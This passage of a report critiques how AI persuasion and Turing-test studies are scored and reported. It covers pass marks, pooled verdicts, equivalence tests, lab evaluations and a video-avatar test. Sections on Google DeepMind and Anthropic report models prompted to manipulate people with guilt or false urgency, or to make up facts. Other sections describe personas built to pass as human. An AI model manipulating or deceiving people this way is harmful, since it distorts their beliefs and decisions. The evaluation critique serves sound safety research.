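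The match in length holds only on average. Models followed instructions about length loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues reset the requested length each day to

(E − pM)/(1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 54 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first half, the next target would be 48.

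Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims without the limits and 12 with them. In the first two experiments, groups that made more claims generally persuaded more. Accuracy mattered little, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, judging from the published increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. A logarithmic curve through the two AI results gives an effect of about 6 points for 4.6 claims, while the debaters achieved 9.7. Skilled people may persuade more with each claim, or they may persuade in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

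With the limits, persuadees also rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like, and about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. If Tomaino is right, people would also argue back more with a partner who seemed human. So the limits could have reduced the AI's effect by making it write less, by slowing its replies or by changing the persuadee's guess about who was writing. An experiment that limited length and added delay separately, and told some people what they were talking to, could distinguish these explanations.

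Whether such limits are fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal length makes sense for testing whether an AI argues better than an expert, just as debating competitions give both sides the same time. It also suits settings such as text messaging, where people don't expect long replies. But a company or campaign using a chatbot has no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before each reply. A test meant to estimate what the system could do to people will therefore understate the risk if it removes the system's ability to write quickly.

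Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Even debaters with 16 hours of preparation therefore had to write every message from scratch. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste, which might make up some of the difference in volume. Letting the AI work at its natural speed while denying people their usual tools favours the AI. A fairer test of real-world ability would let both sides work as they normally do and check that the human messages weren't AI-generated.

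Tadepalli summarises the study as "the best AIs now out-persuade the best humans we can find". Those humans were strangers typing to paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that the result may not apply to a friend or doctor whom someone already trusts. Canvassers may also be more persuasive in person than in a chat window.

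The same AI can look dominant or ordinary depending on what it is compared with. The slowed-down AI moved people about 9.6 points, roughly twice as far as the random lay people did and no further than the coached debaters did. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested 200 people in Hebrew and found that AI and human partners changed their opinions about equally. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Advertisements can't answer objections, so they are easier to beat than a skilled person in conversation, but they may be the right comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its money.

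*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven such studies and, by Tadepalli's account, found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. The individual results varied widely, largely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, so the average doesn't predict the result of any one study.

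## How verdicts are pooled and what counts as passing

Two researchers can disagree about whether an AI passed, even with the same verdicts, if they set different pass marks or combine the verdicts differently. Either choice can matter as much as changing the judges.

### A prediction that became a pass mark

The best-known pass mark is 30%, though Turing never proposed it as one. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, where the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges can be adjusted.

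The organisers of a 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London used the prediction as their pass mark. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program would pass if judges took it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Each of the 30 judges did five tests, and in each test they talked to one human and one of five programs. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The university announced that a computer had passed Turing's test for the first time.

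Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that 10 judges made up that 33%. If Goostman had fooled one judge fewer, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed. The margin of error on 10 out of 30 runs from about 19% to 51%. A program that fools 25% of judges in the long run would still fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in five. If all five programs had been that good and their results independent, the chance that at least one passed would have been about two in three.

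*Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that Goostman had scored 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, so its last two results fell on either side of the pass mark, only four points apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two earlier chatbots did better. PC Therapist fooled 50% of judges in 1991, and Cleverbot fooled more than that in 2011. The encyclopedia considers all three trials too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

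In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, the Canterbury researchers object to the chatbot's persona as well as the pass mark. They suggest that judges may have excused its poor answers because it posed as a foreign 13-year-old. They see a similar device in Jones and Bergen's two-party test, where the prompt told GPT-4 to be young, sassy and bad at maths.

### Half the judges, or as often as a person

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, set a higher passing mark. It offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges in text, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that could also look and sound human. No program won either medal. The most humanlike program each year received a smaller prize, which was $2,000 when the International Herald Tribune (2001) described the contest, so a program could win the annual prize without coming close to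 passing.

Fooling half the judges was also harder in some years than in others. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, a referee's account of the first contest, describes how the organisers limited the topic and tone of conversations to give the computers a chance. Later contests allowed from 5 to 25 minutes. In 2008, the preliminary round used one-to-one conversations and the final used paired ones, according to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*.

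In a three-party test, the human wins every game that the AI loses, so an AI that wins 50% of its games does exactly as well as the people it competes with. In a two-party test, the share of real people judged to be human can be higher or lower than 50%. GPT-4's 54% in the two-party test by Jones and Bergen therefore passes if the threshold is 50%, but fails if the threshold is the rate for real people, which was significantly higher at 67%.

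Another possible pass mark is the man's success rate in Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges in Canterbury were right in 43% of those games, so the man won 57%, and a machine that won half its games would fall short of that mark.

With only 37 games, though, the man's true win rate could be from 41% to 72%. Measuring it to within five points would take about 380 games, not counting any games with a machine. The Canterbury researchers couldn't distinguish the man's result from chance, and they say their statistics alone don't justify preferring one mark over another. They still recommend the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing described.

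The next table applies four pass marks to results from Jones and Bergen's three-party tests. The last column treats the man's 57% as exact.

| AI witness and judges | Win rate | Above 30% | Not significantly below 50% | Significantly above 50% | At least 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, students | 69% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, persona, workers, 15 minutes | 59% | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
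| LLaMA, persona, workers, 15 minutes | 56% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA, persona, students | 45% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5, no persona, workers | 42% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA, no persona, both groups | 38% | Yes | No | No | No |
| ELIZA, workers | 27% | No | No | No | No |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if it meets the second of these marks. They regard the third as a stronger test that nobody had proposed as a requirement. A system that wins 69% of its games isn't strictly indistinguishable from people, since judges respond to it differently. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person would often beat another in the same game.

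### Three judges and twenty-four hours

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Under the terms in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, compared with five or fifteen minutes per game in San Diego. Each trial therefore includes 24 hours of interviews.

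The computer must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The long interviews give judges plenty of evidence, but three judges are so few that luck could decide the bet. Suppose a computer is exactly as humanlike as the three people, so that each judge ranks the four in random order and calls the lowest one a machine. The computer then has only a 56% chance of finishing in the top two, slightly above half because ties count in its favour. Under these assumptions, any computer that passes the ranking also wins the vote, so its overall chance of passing is also 56%.

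The rules also require at least three trials per session but don't explain how to combine them. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitation has an 18% chance of passing all three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and a 92% chance of passing at least one. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a neutral third, is supposed to settle the details. It would need to choose how to combine the trials before the session, since the choice could decide who wins.

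### One model, several averages

Chance has less effect on larger tests, but researchers still have to decide which games to pool. LLaMA's score in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests depends heavily on that choice.

| LLaMA games counted | AI wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, online workers | 90 of 139 | 65% |
| Persona, students | 49 of 108 | 45% |
| Persona, both groups | 139 of 247 | 56% |
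| No persona, both groups | 47 of 123 | 38% |
| All of the above | 186 of 370 | 50% |

The 56% depends on the mix of judges. If the students had played three quarters of the games, the same two win rates would have averaged about 50%.

Pooling also affects the statistical conclusion. LLaMA's persona did slightly worse than chance among students, a difference that could easily be luck, but clearly better among workers. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Jones and Bergen pool the two groups and describe the resulting 56% as not significantly different from the human rate. A simple test on the pooled counts gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, so whether the result is significant depends on the version of the test.

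Adding the games without a persona brings LLaMA's win rate to 50%, the rate a perfect imitation of a human would get, but only because two departures from chance cancel out. Judges mostly recognised LLaMA when it had no persona, and the workers mostly chose it over the real human when it used the persona. If LLaMA's true win rate were the same in all four combinations of prompt and judges, differences this large would arise by luck far less than once in a thousand tests.

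An average over prompts could still be useful if it weighted each prompt by how often it is used in practice. For example, a company that knew a third of its users' chatbots had no persona could give the no-persona prompt a third of the weight and the persona prompt two thirds. A laboratory worried about deliberate impersonation would want the score for the best prompt, because someone trying to deceive people would use that prompt.

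### Letting a panel vote

Researchers can also combine several judges' verdicts on the same conversation and count the majority as one verdict. If each of n judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. For five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the three terms are 0.346 (exactly three right), 0.259 (four) and 0.078 (five), or 68% in total.

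| Judges on the panel | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 27% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 3 | 65% | 18% |
| 5 | 68% | 13% |
| 11 | 75% | 5% |

The accuracy in the second column is close to that of the San Diego students across all systems. The third column is how often judges picked the human over GPT-4.5 with its persona. Most of them chose the AI, so a majority vote makes a panel less accurate than a single judge. Five-judge panels would raise GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 87%, while an AI that won 40% of its games against single judges would drop to 32%. Because a vote exaggerates the judges' existing tendency, win rates from panels can't be compared with win rates from single judges.

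The independence assumption usually fails, because some conversations mislead nearly everyone. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the conversations and 30% of the time on the other half, so each judge averages 60%. A majority vote of five judges is right 99% of the time on the easy conversations but only 16% of the time on the hard ones, for an average of 58%. The panel is slightly less accurate than a single judge, and adding more judges would lower its accuracy towards 50%.

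Real judges do share errors. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, students who read a transcript agreed with the live judge's verdict 68% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 54% of the time, given how often each group called humans and AIs human. Some of the extra agreement probably arose because some AI witnesses were easier to identify than others, but a panel would face that mixture too.

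Votes work much better when the judges are skilled and make different mistakes. The five expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues missed an average of about one in eight AI-written articles, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. If five equally good readers had made independent errors, their vote would have been wrong on about three.

Turing suggested a jury in a 1952 radio broadcast, though *A Rigorous Turing Test* notes that he gave few details. It is unclear whether jurors should talk before they vote. Discussion could help if one juror has spotted a contradiction that the others missed. But it could also let one confident juror spread a mistake, and then the jurors' votes together would contain little more information than a single vote. Recording each juror's verdict before and after the discussion would show which happened.

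### Failing to beat chance

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a system passes unless its win rate is significantly below 50%, so smaller tests are easier to pass. A system that wins two games out of ten passes, though narrowly (p = 0.055). ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games, and at that rate it would pass a ten-game test about 70% of the time.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion for passing depends on confirming a null result. They included ELIZA as a check, and its failure shows that their judges and sample were good enough to detect a system that wins 23% of its games. A system that wins 42% is much harder to detect. Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%), which isn't significantly below 50%. At the same win rate over 760 games, it would have failed decisively.

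The students' verdicts on LLaMA with its persona have the same limitation. A test with 108 games would usually detect a true win rate of 38% or less, but would often miss one of 42% or 45%. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this comparison, although its z-score of −0.961 corresponds to 0.17. LLaMA passes with either value.)

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose the largest difference they're willing to ignore, such as 10 points either side of 50%. They then declare the system equivalent to a human only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%. This amounts to two tests, one to reject a true rate of 40% or less and one to reject 60% or more, each with a 5% risk of error. A small sample produces a wide interval, which makes passing harder under this test.

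LLaMA with its persona doesn't pass the equivalence test with either group. Its interval is too wide among students, at 38% to 53%, and mostly too high among workers, at 58% to 71%. Pooling the two groups gives 51% to 61%, which goes just over the limit. The only LLaMA figure that passes is the 50% average over all prompts and judges, with an interval from 46% to 55%, but that average pools games that shouldn't be combined, and an equivalence test can't correct for that.

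If a system's true win rate were exactly 50%, a test would need about 210 games to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 860 games to show it within 5. Tests of that size are feasible, since Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games in their two studies of five-minute games, but they spread those games over six systems and two groups of judges.

For a laboratory assessing the risk of deception, the lower limit may be more useful than the upper one. A system that wins 70% of its games isn't equivalent to a human, but it is more worrying than one that wins 50%. The laboratory could set a win rate it considers dangerous, such as 40%, and call the system safe only if the whole interval for its win rate lies below that. A small test would then make safety harder to show, because its interval would be wide.

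Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the judges who took part. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features of written answers, such as typos, punctuation and length. It separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4's. The human results given earlier for GPT-5's answers correspond to accuracies of only about 55% and 65%. So the text contained evidence that most people didn't use well. More practice or a better list of clues might change people's results even if the AI stayed the same.

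### Many verdicts from the same judge

Statistical tests usually treat every verdict as a separate piece of evidence. If one judge gives four verdicts, they're likely to have something in common, because the judge may be unusually perceptive or may call everyone human. When each judge gives m verdicts and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of r, N verdicts carry about as much information as

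N/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 254 games, four verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, that is 254/1.3, or about 195. The margin of error grows by 14%.

GPT-4.5 with its persona played 254 games in San Diego, but each judge met it only once, so the correction doesn't apply to its 73% win rate. It does apply when researchers pool games against different systems. The human witnesses also recurred across games. Each participant was a witness in up to four, so someone who comes across as robotic could have lost to the same AI more than once.

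A correlation of 0.1 may also be too high for a three-party test, where a leaning towards "human" can't affect the verdict, so the correlation has to come mainly from differences in skill. If judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, the correlation is only 0.10²/0.25 = 0.04. It could be much higher in a two-party test, where judges can also differ in how readily they say "human".

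The loss becomes serious when a few people judge many conversations. With the same correlation of 0.1, 300 verdicts from three judges are worth only about 28 independent ones. More verdicts from the same three judges could never raise that number above 30, so a laboratory with a small in-house panel needs more judges rather than more conversations. The Canterbury researchers avoided the problem by letting each person take part in only one game.

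### How far opinions move and how many people switch

Persuasion researchers have to choose between averaging how far opinions move and counting the people who change sides. Suppose an AI moves everyone up 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If opinions start evenly spread between 40 and 60, half the people cross the midpoint. If half the people start at 10 and half at 90, nobody crosses it. If opinions follow a more typical bell curve, centred on 45 with a standard deviation of 25, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 42% to 58%.

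An average can also hide large differences between people, as in the conversations about social media that Moore and colleagues studied. A laboratory that published only the average could miss a risk to a susceptible minority.

Researchers who count the people who switch to the AI's side should also subtract those who switch away from it. If 20% of people who talked to an AI switched to its side and 8% switched away, the net gain is 12 percentage points. Researchers then subtract the control group's net gain from that figure.

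The two measures may also come from different questions. For example, after Velez and colleagues' open conversation about basic income, opinion shifted by 12 points and support for a $1,500 payment rose by 21 points.

### Averaging studies of AI and human persuaders

A meta-analysis pools whole studies rather than individual verdicts, so it has to put different measures on a common scale. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It divided each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. On average, the AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 0–100 scale, that is an advantage of 0.6 points, with a margin from 1.5 points behind the humans to 2.7 points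 ahead.

Although this margin is narrow, results varied widely between studies, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from about 7 points in favour of humans to 8 points in favour of AI, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that assumes the comparisons had similar weights.

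The studies also measured different outcomes. Most used ratings of agreement or policy support, but one used the share of quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer. In two comparisons, participants rated how effective a message seemed, which may not match how much it changed their minds. The meta-analysis used measures of behaviour or intentions where a study reported them, and otherwise used what was available.

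To explain the variation, the researchers compared models, topics and formats. None of these made a significant difference on its own. In a combined analysis, all three did, and together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. That result is fragile because the analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 comparisons, and the researchers warn of overfitting.

Three details give more reason for caution. The combined analysis estimates an AI lead of 0.44 standard deviations for its reference point, interactive conversations about health with GPT-4, but none of the studies tested interactive conversations about health. For Claude in an interactive quiz, the coefficients add up to −0.07, a slight lead for humans. Yet Claude beat the humans in the only study of that kind, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues. The list of studies has seven comparisons with single messages and five with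 conversations, while the analysis by format has eight and four.

The researchers finished searching for studies in May 2025, but five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven of the 12 used single messages rather than conversations. When the researchers added the studies in order of date, the average moved from a slight human lead towards zero. Newer studies also used conversations more often, so better models may not explain the change.

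Hackenburg and colleagues, who later compared AI with debaters and canvassers, write that the question "is no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). The AI's leads of about 4 to 8 points in their study would be 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations, again assuming a standard deviation of 30 points. Those leads are above the margin of error for the 2025 average, but within the range expected for a single new study given how much the earlier studies varied. An updated meta-analysis could report a larger average simply because it included more long conversations with recent models. To tell whether AI had become more persuasive, researchers would need to compare old and new models in the same format, on the same topics and against the same people.

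## What laboratories report and what they would need to report

Readers can allow for an unusual mix of judges or a low pass mark only if the developer has published who the judges were and what the pass mark was. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used human participants to test how persuasive their models are. Their reports range from a long paper with public materials to a few paragraphs in a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks.

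### Google DeepMind's studies

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which paid participants chatted with Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The recorded outcomes included whether participants clicked on a suspicious link, gave money to charity or came to believe a false answer.

The research behind the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro was much larger. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowdworking platforms for nine studies on public policy, investing and health in Britain, the United States and India. People who talked to the model exchanged at least five turns with it. They could then act on their final opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, so the studies measured behaviour as well as belief.

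Google released the model in November 2025, but the detailed results by topic and country came in the March 2026 paper. The model changed more beliefs about public policy than the one-sided information cards did, whether or not its prompt told it to manipulate people. On health, it changed more beliefs than the cards only when the prompt explicitly told it to manipulate.

Akbulut and colleagues pooled data from the three countries to calculate their odds ratios, although outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They conclude that results from one region may not apply in another. That is plausible, but these comparisons can't show that the model's influence differed between countries, because they combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards.

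Suppose 20% of card readers and 33% of people who talked to the model change sides in one country, and 40% and 57% do in another. The odds ratio is about 2 in both countries, even though people in the second change sides much more often. Combining equal numbers from each country gives 30% and 45%, and an odds ratio of about 1.9, which is lower than in either country. Readers need the counts for each condition within each country to see how often people changed sides and whether combining the countries lowered the odds ratio.

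The money at stake also varied. In the policy studies, participants could give away a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180. In the investment studies, they could stake $1, £1 or ₹180. The American and British amounts were two thirds lower in the investment studies, while the Indian amount was the same, so the stakes might explain some differences in how people used their money.

These studies can't show whether expertise protects people. The researchers invented the investment funds and the food supplements, so nobody could know anything about them. In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window. This rule was meant to stop them from looking up non-profits that didn't exist, but it also stopped them from checking what the model told them. The control group read cards instead of talking to a person, so the results don't show whether the model manipulates people better than a human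 would.

Akbulut and colleagues also had an AI judge count uses of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the policy conversations. Its ratings had been checked against more than 5,400 human annotations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it didn't, yet the two versions changed beliefs at about the same rate. A developer that publishes only how often its model uses such tactics therefore tells readers little about how well the model manipulates people. Simulated participants don't solve the problem, since the model used the tactics more often with them than with real people.

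### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared the persuasiveness of GPT-4o and professional writers on political topics, using articles by both and chatbot conversations with GPT-4o. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the humans in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated its persuasion risk as just above the threshold between low and medium. If OpenAI counted any lead as doing better, the humans did at least as well in the other nine comparisons, but if it counted only statistically significant leads, three is far more than chance would usually produce.

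OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. Conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. These figures are ratios, so 65% could mean 6.5 points against 10, or 0.65 against 1. The system card's short account doesn't say how long the conversations lasted, what anyone was paid or how OpenAI chose the human speakers.

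For the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), people rated replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, and OpenAI's best models scored between 80% and 90%. The raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their opinion.

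OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings, but how much information they provide depends on how many people gave them. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 ratings are equivalent to 2,500 independent ratings if 1,000 people gave them, but only 97 if ten people did.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may reduce harm, but they don't give outsiders a persuasion score to compare with the previous model's.

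Anthropic has published more about its method. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) had 3,832 people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading one argument of about 250 words. A control group read arguments against undisputed facts. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those by human writers, who could win a bonus for being the most convincing.

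The AI's score was an average over four prompts, one of which allowed the model to make things up. That prompt produced the most persuasive arguments, so the average understates what someone willing to lie could achieve. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said researchers didn't yet understand this ability well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

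| Test | Participants | Length | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 10,101 crowdworkers in three countries | At least five turns | One-sided information cards | Odds ratio for each topic |
| OpenAI, voice, 2024 | Over 3,800 Americans | Audio clip or conversation | Human clips or conversations | Percentage of the human effect |
| OpenAI, Reddit, 2024 | Raters who gave 3,000 ratings | One reply | Reddit users' replies | Chance of getting a higher rating |
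| Anthropic, 2024 | 3,832 readers | One argument | Paid human writers | Change on a seven-point scale |

Nobody can use these four scores to rank the companies' models.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises conversations of several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

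Single-message tests do not cover the first of those concerns. Tests on online workers also provide little evidence about high-stakes decision-makers, such as ministers or bank executives, who may know more about the subject and hold firmer opinions. The closest match to undetected influence is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income.

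The Code calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations. It lists several acceptable methods, including simulations and studies with people, but it doesn't specify a number of judges or a conversation length, or require a control group. Developers send their results to the EU's AI Office with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five conversations would show officials how the model argues, but not how the developer recruited participants or combined their answers. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

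The law also covers harms that researchers can't create in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. For ethical reasons, they measured small apparent losses instead. Better reporting wouldn't show whether a model that persuades someone to give up £1.20 of a £3 bonus could also persuade them to give up their savings.

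### A video Turing test with 54 people

On 1 October 2026, Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes talking video avatars, announced that its new model had passed the "real-time, video Turing test". According to the company's *Griffin*, 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with the model thought they had talked to a human.

The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech gives more detail in *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026). The participants came from an independent research platform and expected to talk to another participant about what they were most looking forward to this year. After the call, they rated their partner in several ways, and only in the last question were they asked whether they had thought the partner might not be a real person. Of the 54 people who talked to Griffin-Lite, a preview version, 26 (48%) took it for a human, with a margin of error from 35% to 61%.

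An older system from the same company, used as a check witness, fooled only 1 of 41 people under the same procedure. The gap between the two systems is much too large to be due to chance. If the two groups of participants were similar, this is good evidence that the newer system is far more convincing.

This result is much weaker evidence that the new model is as convincing as a person, because no participants unknowingly had the same call with a real human. DeepTech lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the small sample and short calls. The next table uses the bell-curve model to show what the 48% would mean at different human rates.

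| Real callers judged to be human | d′ | Griffin's expected win rate in a three-party test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 49% |
| 67% | 0.49 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.33 | 17% |
| 98% | 2.10 | 7% |

Judges called 67% of real people human in the typed two-party test by Jones and Bergen, but those judges knew they might be talking to an AI. People who expect a video call with another participant, and get one, would probably call nearly all of their partners human. If so, Griffin would be easy to tell from a person in a side-by-side comparison.

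About ten one-minute calls between participants could have filled this gap. Each call gives two verdicts on real people, and if participants had judged 90% of real callers to be human, about 20 verdicts would very probably have been enough to show a significant difference from Griffin's 26 of 54.

How participants learned that their partner might be an AI could have raised or lowered the score. They had no reason to look for one during the call, which should have helped Griffin, but being asked whether the partner might not be real can itself make people suspicious. It is also unclear how someone should answer if they briefly wondered about it and then dismissed the idea. Another team would need the exact wording of the question and the rule for counting such answers.

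Most of the people who became suspicious did so within the first 20 seconds, according to DeepTech. If suspicion had arisen at a steady rate among those who weren't yet suspicious, only about 42% of these people would have become suspicious that early. This suggests that fewer people would have become suspicious of Griffin in a second minute than in the first. But participants reported their suspicions after the call and may have misremembered the timing.

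Readers can easily miss these details. Without any warning, 28 of the 54 participants recognised within a minute that something was wrong, but in Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes the announced pass to mean that people can't tell Griffin from a real person. His concern about scams doesn't depend on that reading, since fooling half the people he calls would be enough for a scammer.

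DeepTech's announcement also reports results on VideoFDB, an NVIDIA benchmark for video conversations that is graded by a language model. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own behaviour in conversation, close to the human reference score of 3.92, even though more than half the participants in the human test noticed the AI. Its median response time on the benchmark was 1.9 seconds, compared with about 0.9 for humans, and this delay may be one of the clues people noticed.

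*Human or Machine?* used a more demanding design for speech. It collected 2,968 judgments on dialogues involving nine AI systems and 28 human participants, and none of the systems passed. Griffin's 48% doesn't show that it would have done better on that test, because the test's judges knew their task was to tell people from machines.

To repeat the Griffin test, another team would need more than the published headline.

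| Part of the test | Known from the published accounts | Also needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 54 people from a research platform | Name of the platform, country, age, pay and screening rules |
| Call | One minute, on an assigned topic | Full instructions and what happened when a connection failed |
| Verdict | Last question of a survey | Exact wording, answer options and scoring rule |
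| AI | Griffin-Lite | The same version, face, voice and prompt |
| Delay | 0.43 seconds on average on an NVIDIA H100 chip | Delay that participants experienced over their own connections |
| Older system | Fooled 1 of 41 | Dates of the calls and the way people were divided between systems |

The AI itself is the hardest item to get. The company has given Griffin-Lite only to a small group of trusted testers, partly because people could easily mistake it for a person. DeepTech adds that since August 2026, EU law has required AI systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI. Another team could still run the procedure with a different avatar and human callers, which would at least show how often participants correctly identify humans.

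Exclusions matter a lot in a test this small. If a company left out ten calls after which everyone had recognised the AI, a true rate of 41% (26 of 64) would appear as 48% (26 of 54). Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026), an earlier comparison of avatars by the same company, guarded against this by fixing four exclusion rules before the first call. It also hid the name of each avatar's maker until participants had submitted their final answers.

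### What to put in a report

To compare two scores, readers need to know which conditions differed and have enough numbers to judge how much those differences matter. Repeating a test takes more information, because another team needs the actual materials. The last column of the next table gives one piece of evidence for each item.

| Needed to compare scores | Also needed to repeat the test | Why it matters |
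|---|---|---|
| Where the judges came from, and their score on a separate test of skill | Recruitment notice, screening questions and skill test | LLaMA with a persona won 45% of games against students and 65% against online workers |
| Two-party, three-party or transcript format, and the share of AIs | Screen layout and order of witnesses | GPTZero was right 77% of the time on single transcripts and 89% on pairs |
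| Time allowed, time used and messages from each side | Rules for stopping early and limits on message length | LLaMA's win rate was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute ones, though chance could explain the gap |
| Pay, and what judges knew about the task | Full instructions and the bonus formula | People told to find the AI's answer did better than people told to find the human's |
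| Model version and type of prompt | Full prompt and settings | Transcript judges called GPT-4o human 84% or 30% of the time, depending on its prompt |
| Average length of replies and delay before them | Delay formula and length instructions | An AI limited to human speed and length lost its lead over coached debaters |
| Results for human witnesses, human persuaders or a control group | Their recruitment, instructions, preparation, pay and tools | GPT-4.5 moved opinion 10.5 points against no persuasion and 3.6 against a written message |
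| Number of people who started, dropped out or were left out | Exclusion rules with the date they were fixed | Fewer than a third of the people who registered for the Italian study finished it |
| Counts for each system, prompt and group of judges | Anonymous individual verdicts, with a code for each judge | LLaMA's average of 56% hid the 20-point gap between students and workers |
| Pooling rule and pass mark | Analysis code | A vote by five judges would raise GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 87% |
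| Result for a check witness | The check system and its settings | Judges in one small test might fail to catch even ELIZA |
| For persuasion, when people gave their final opinion | Wording of the question and follow-up schedule | About 40% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month |

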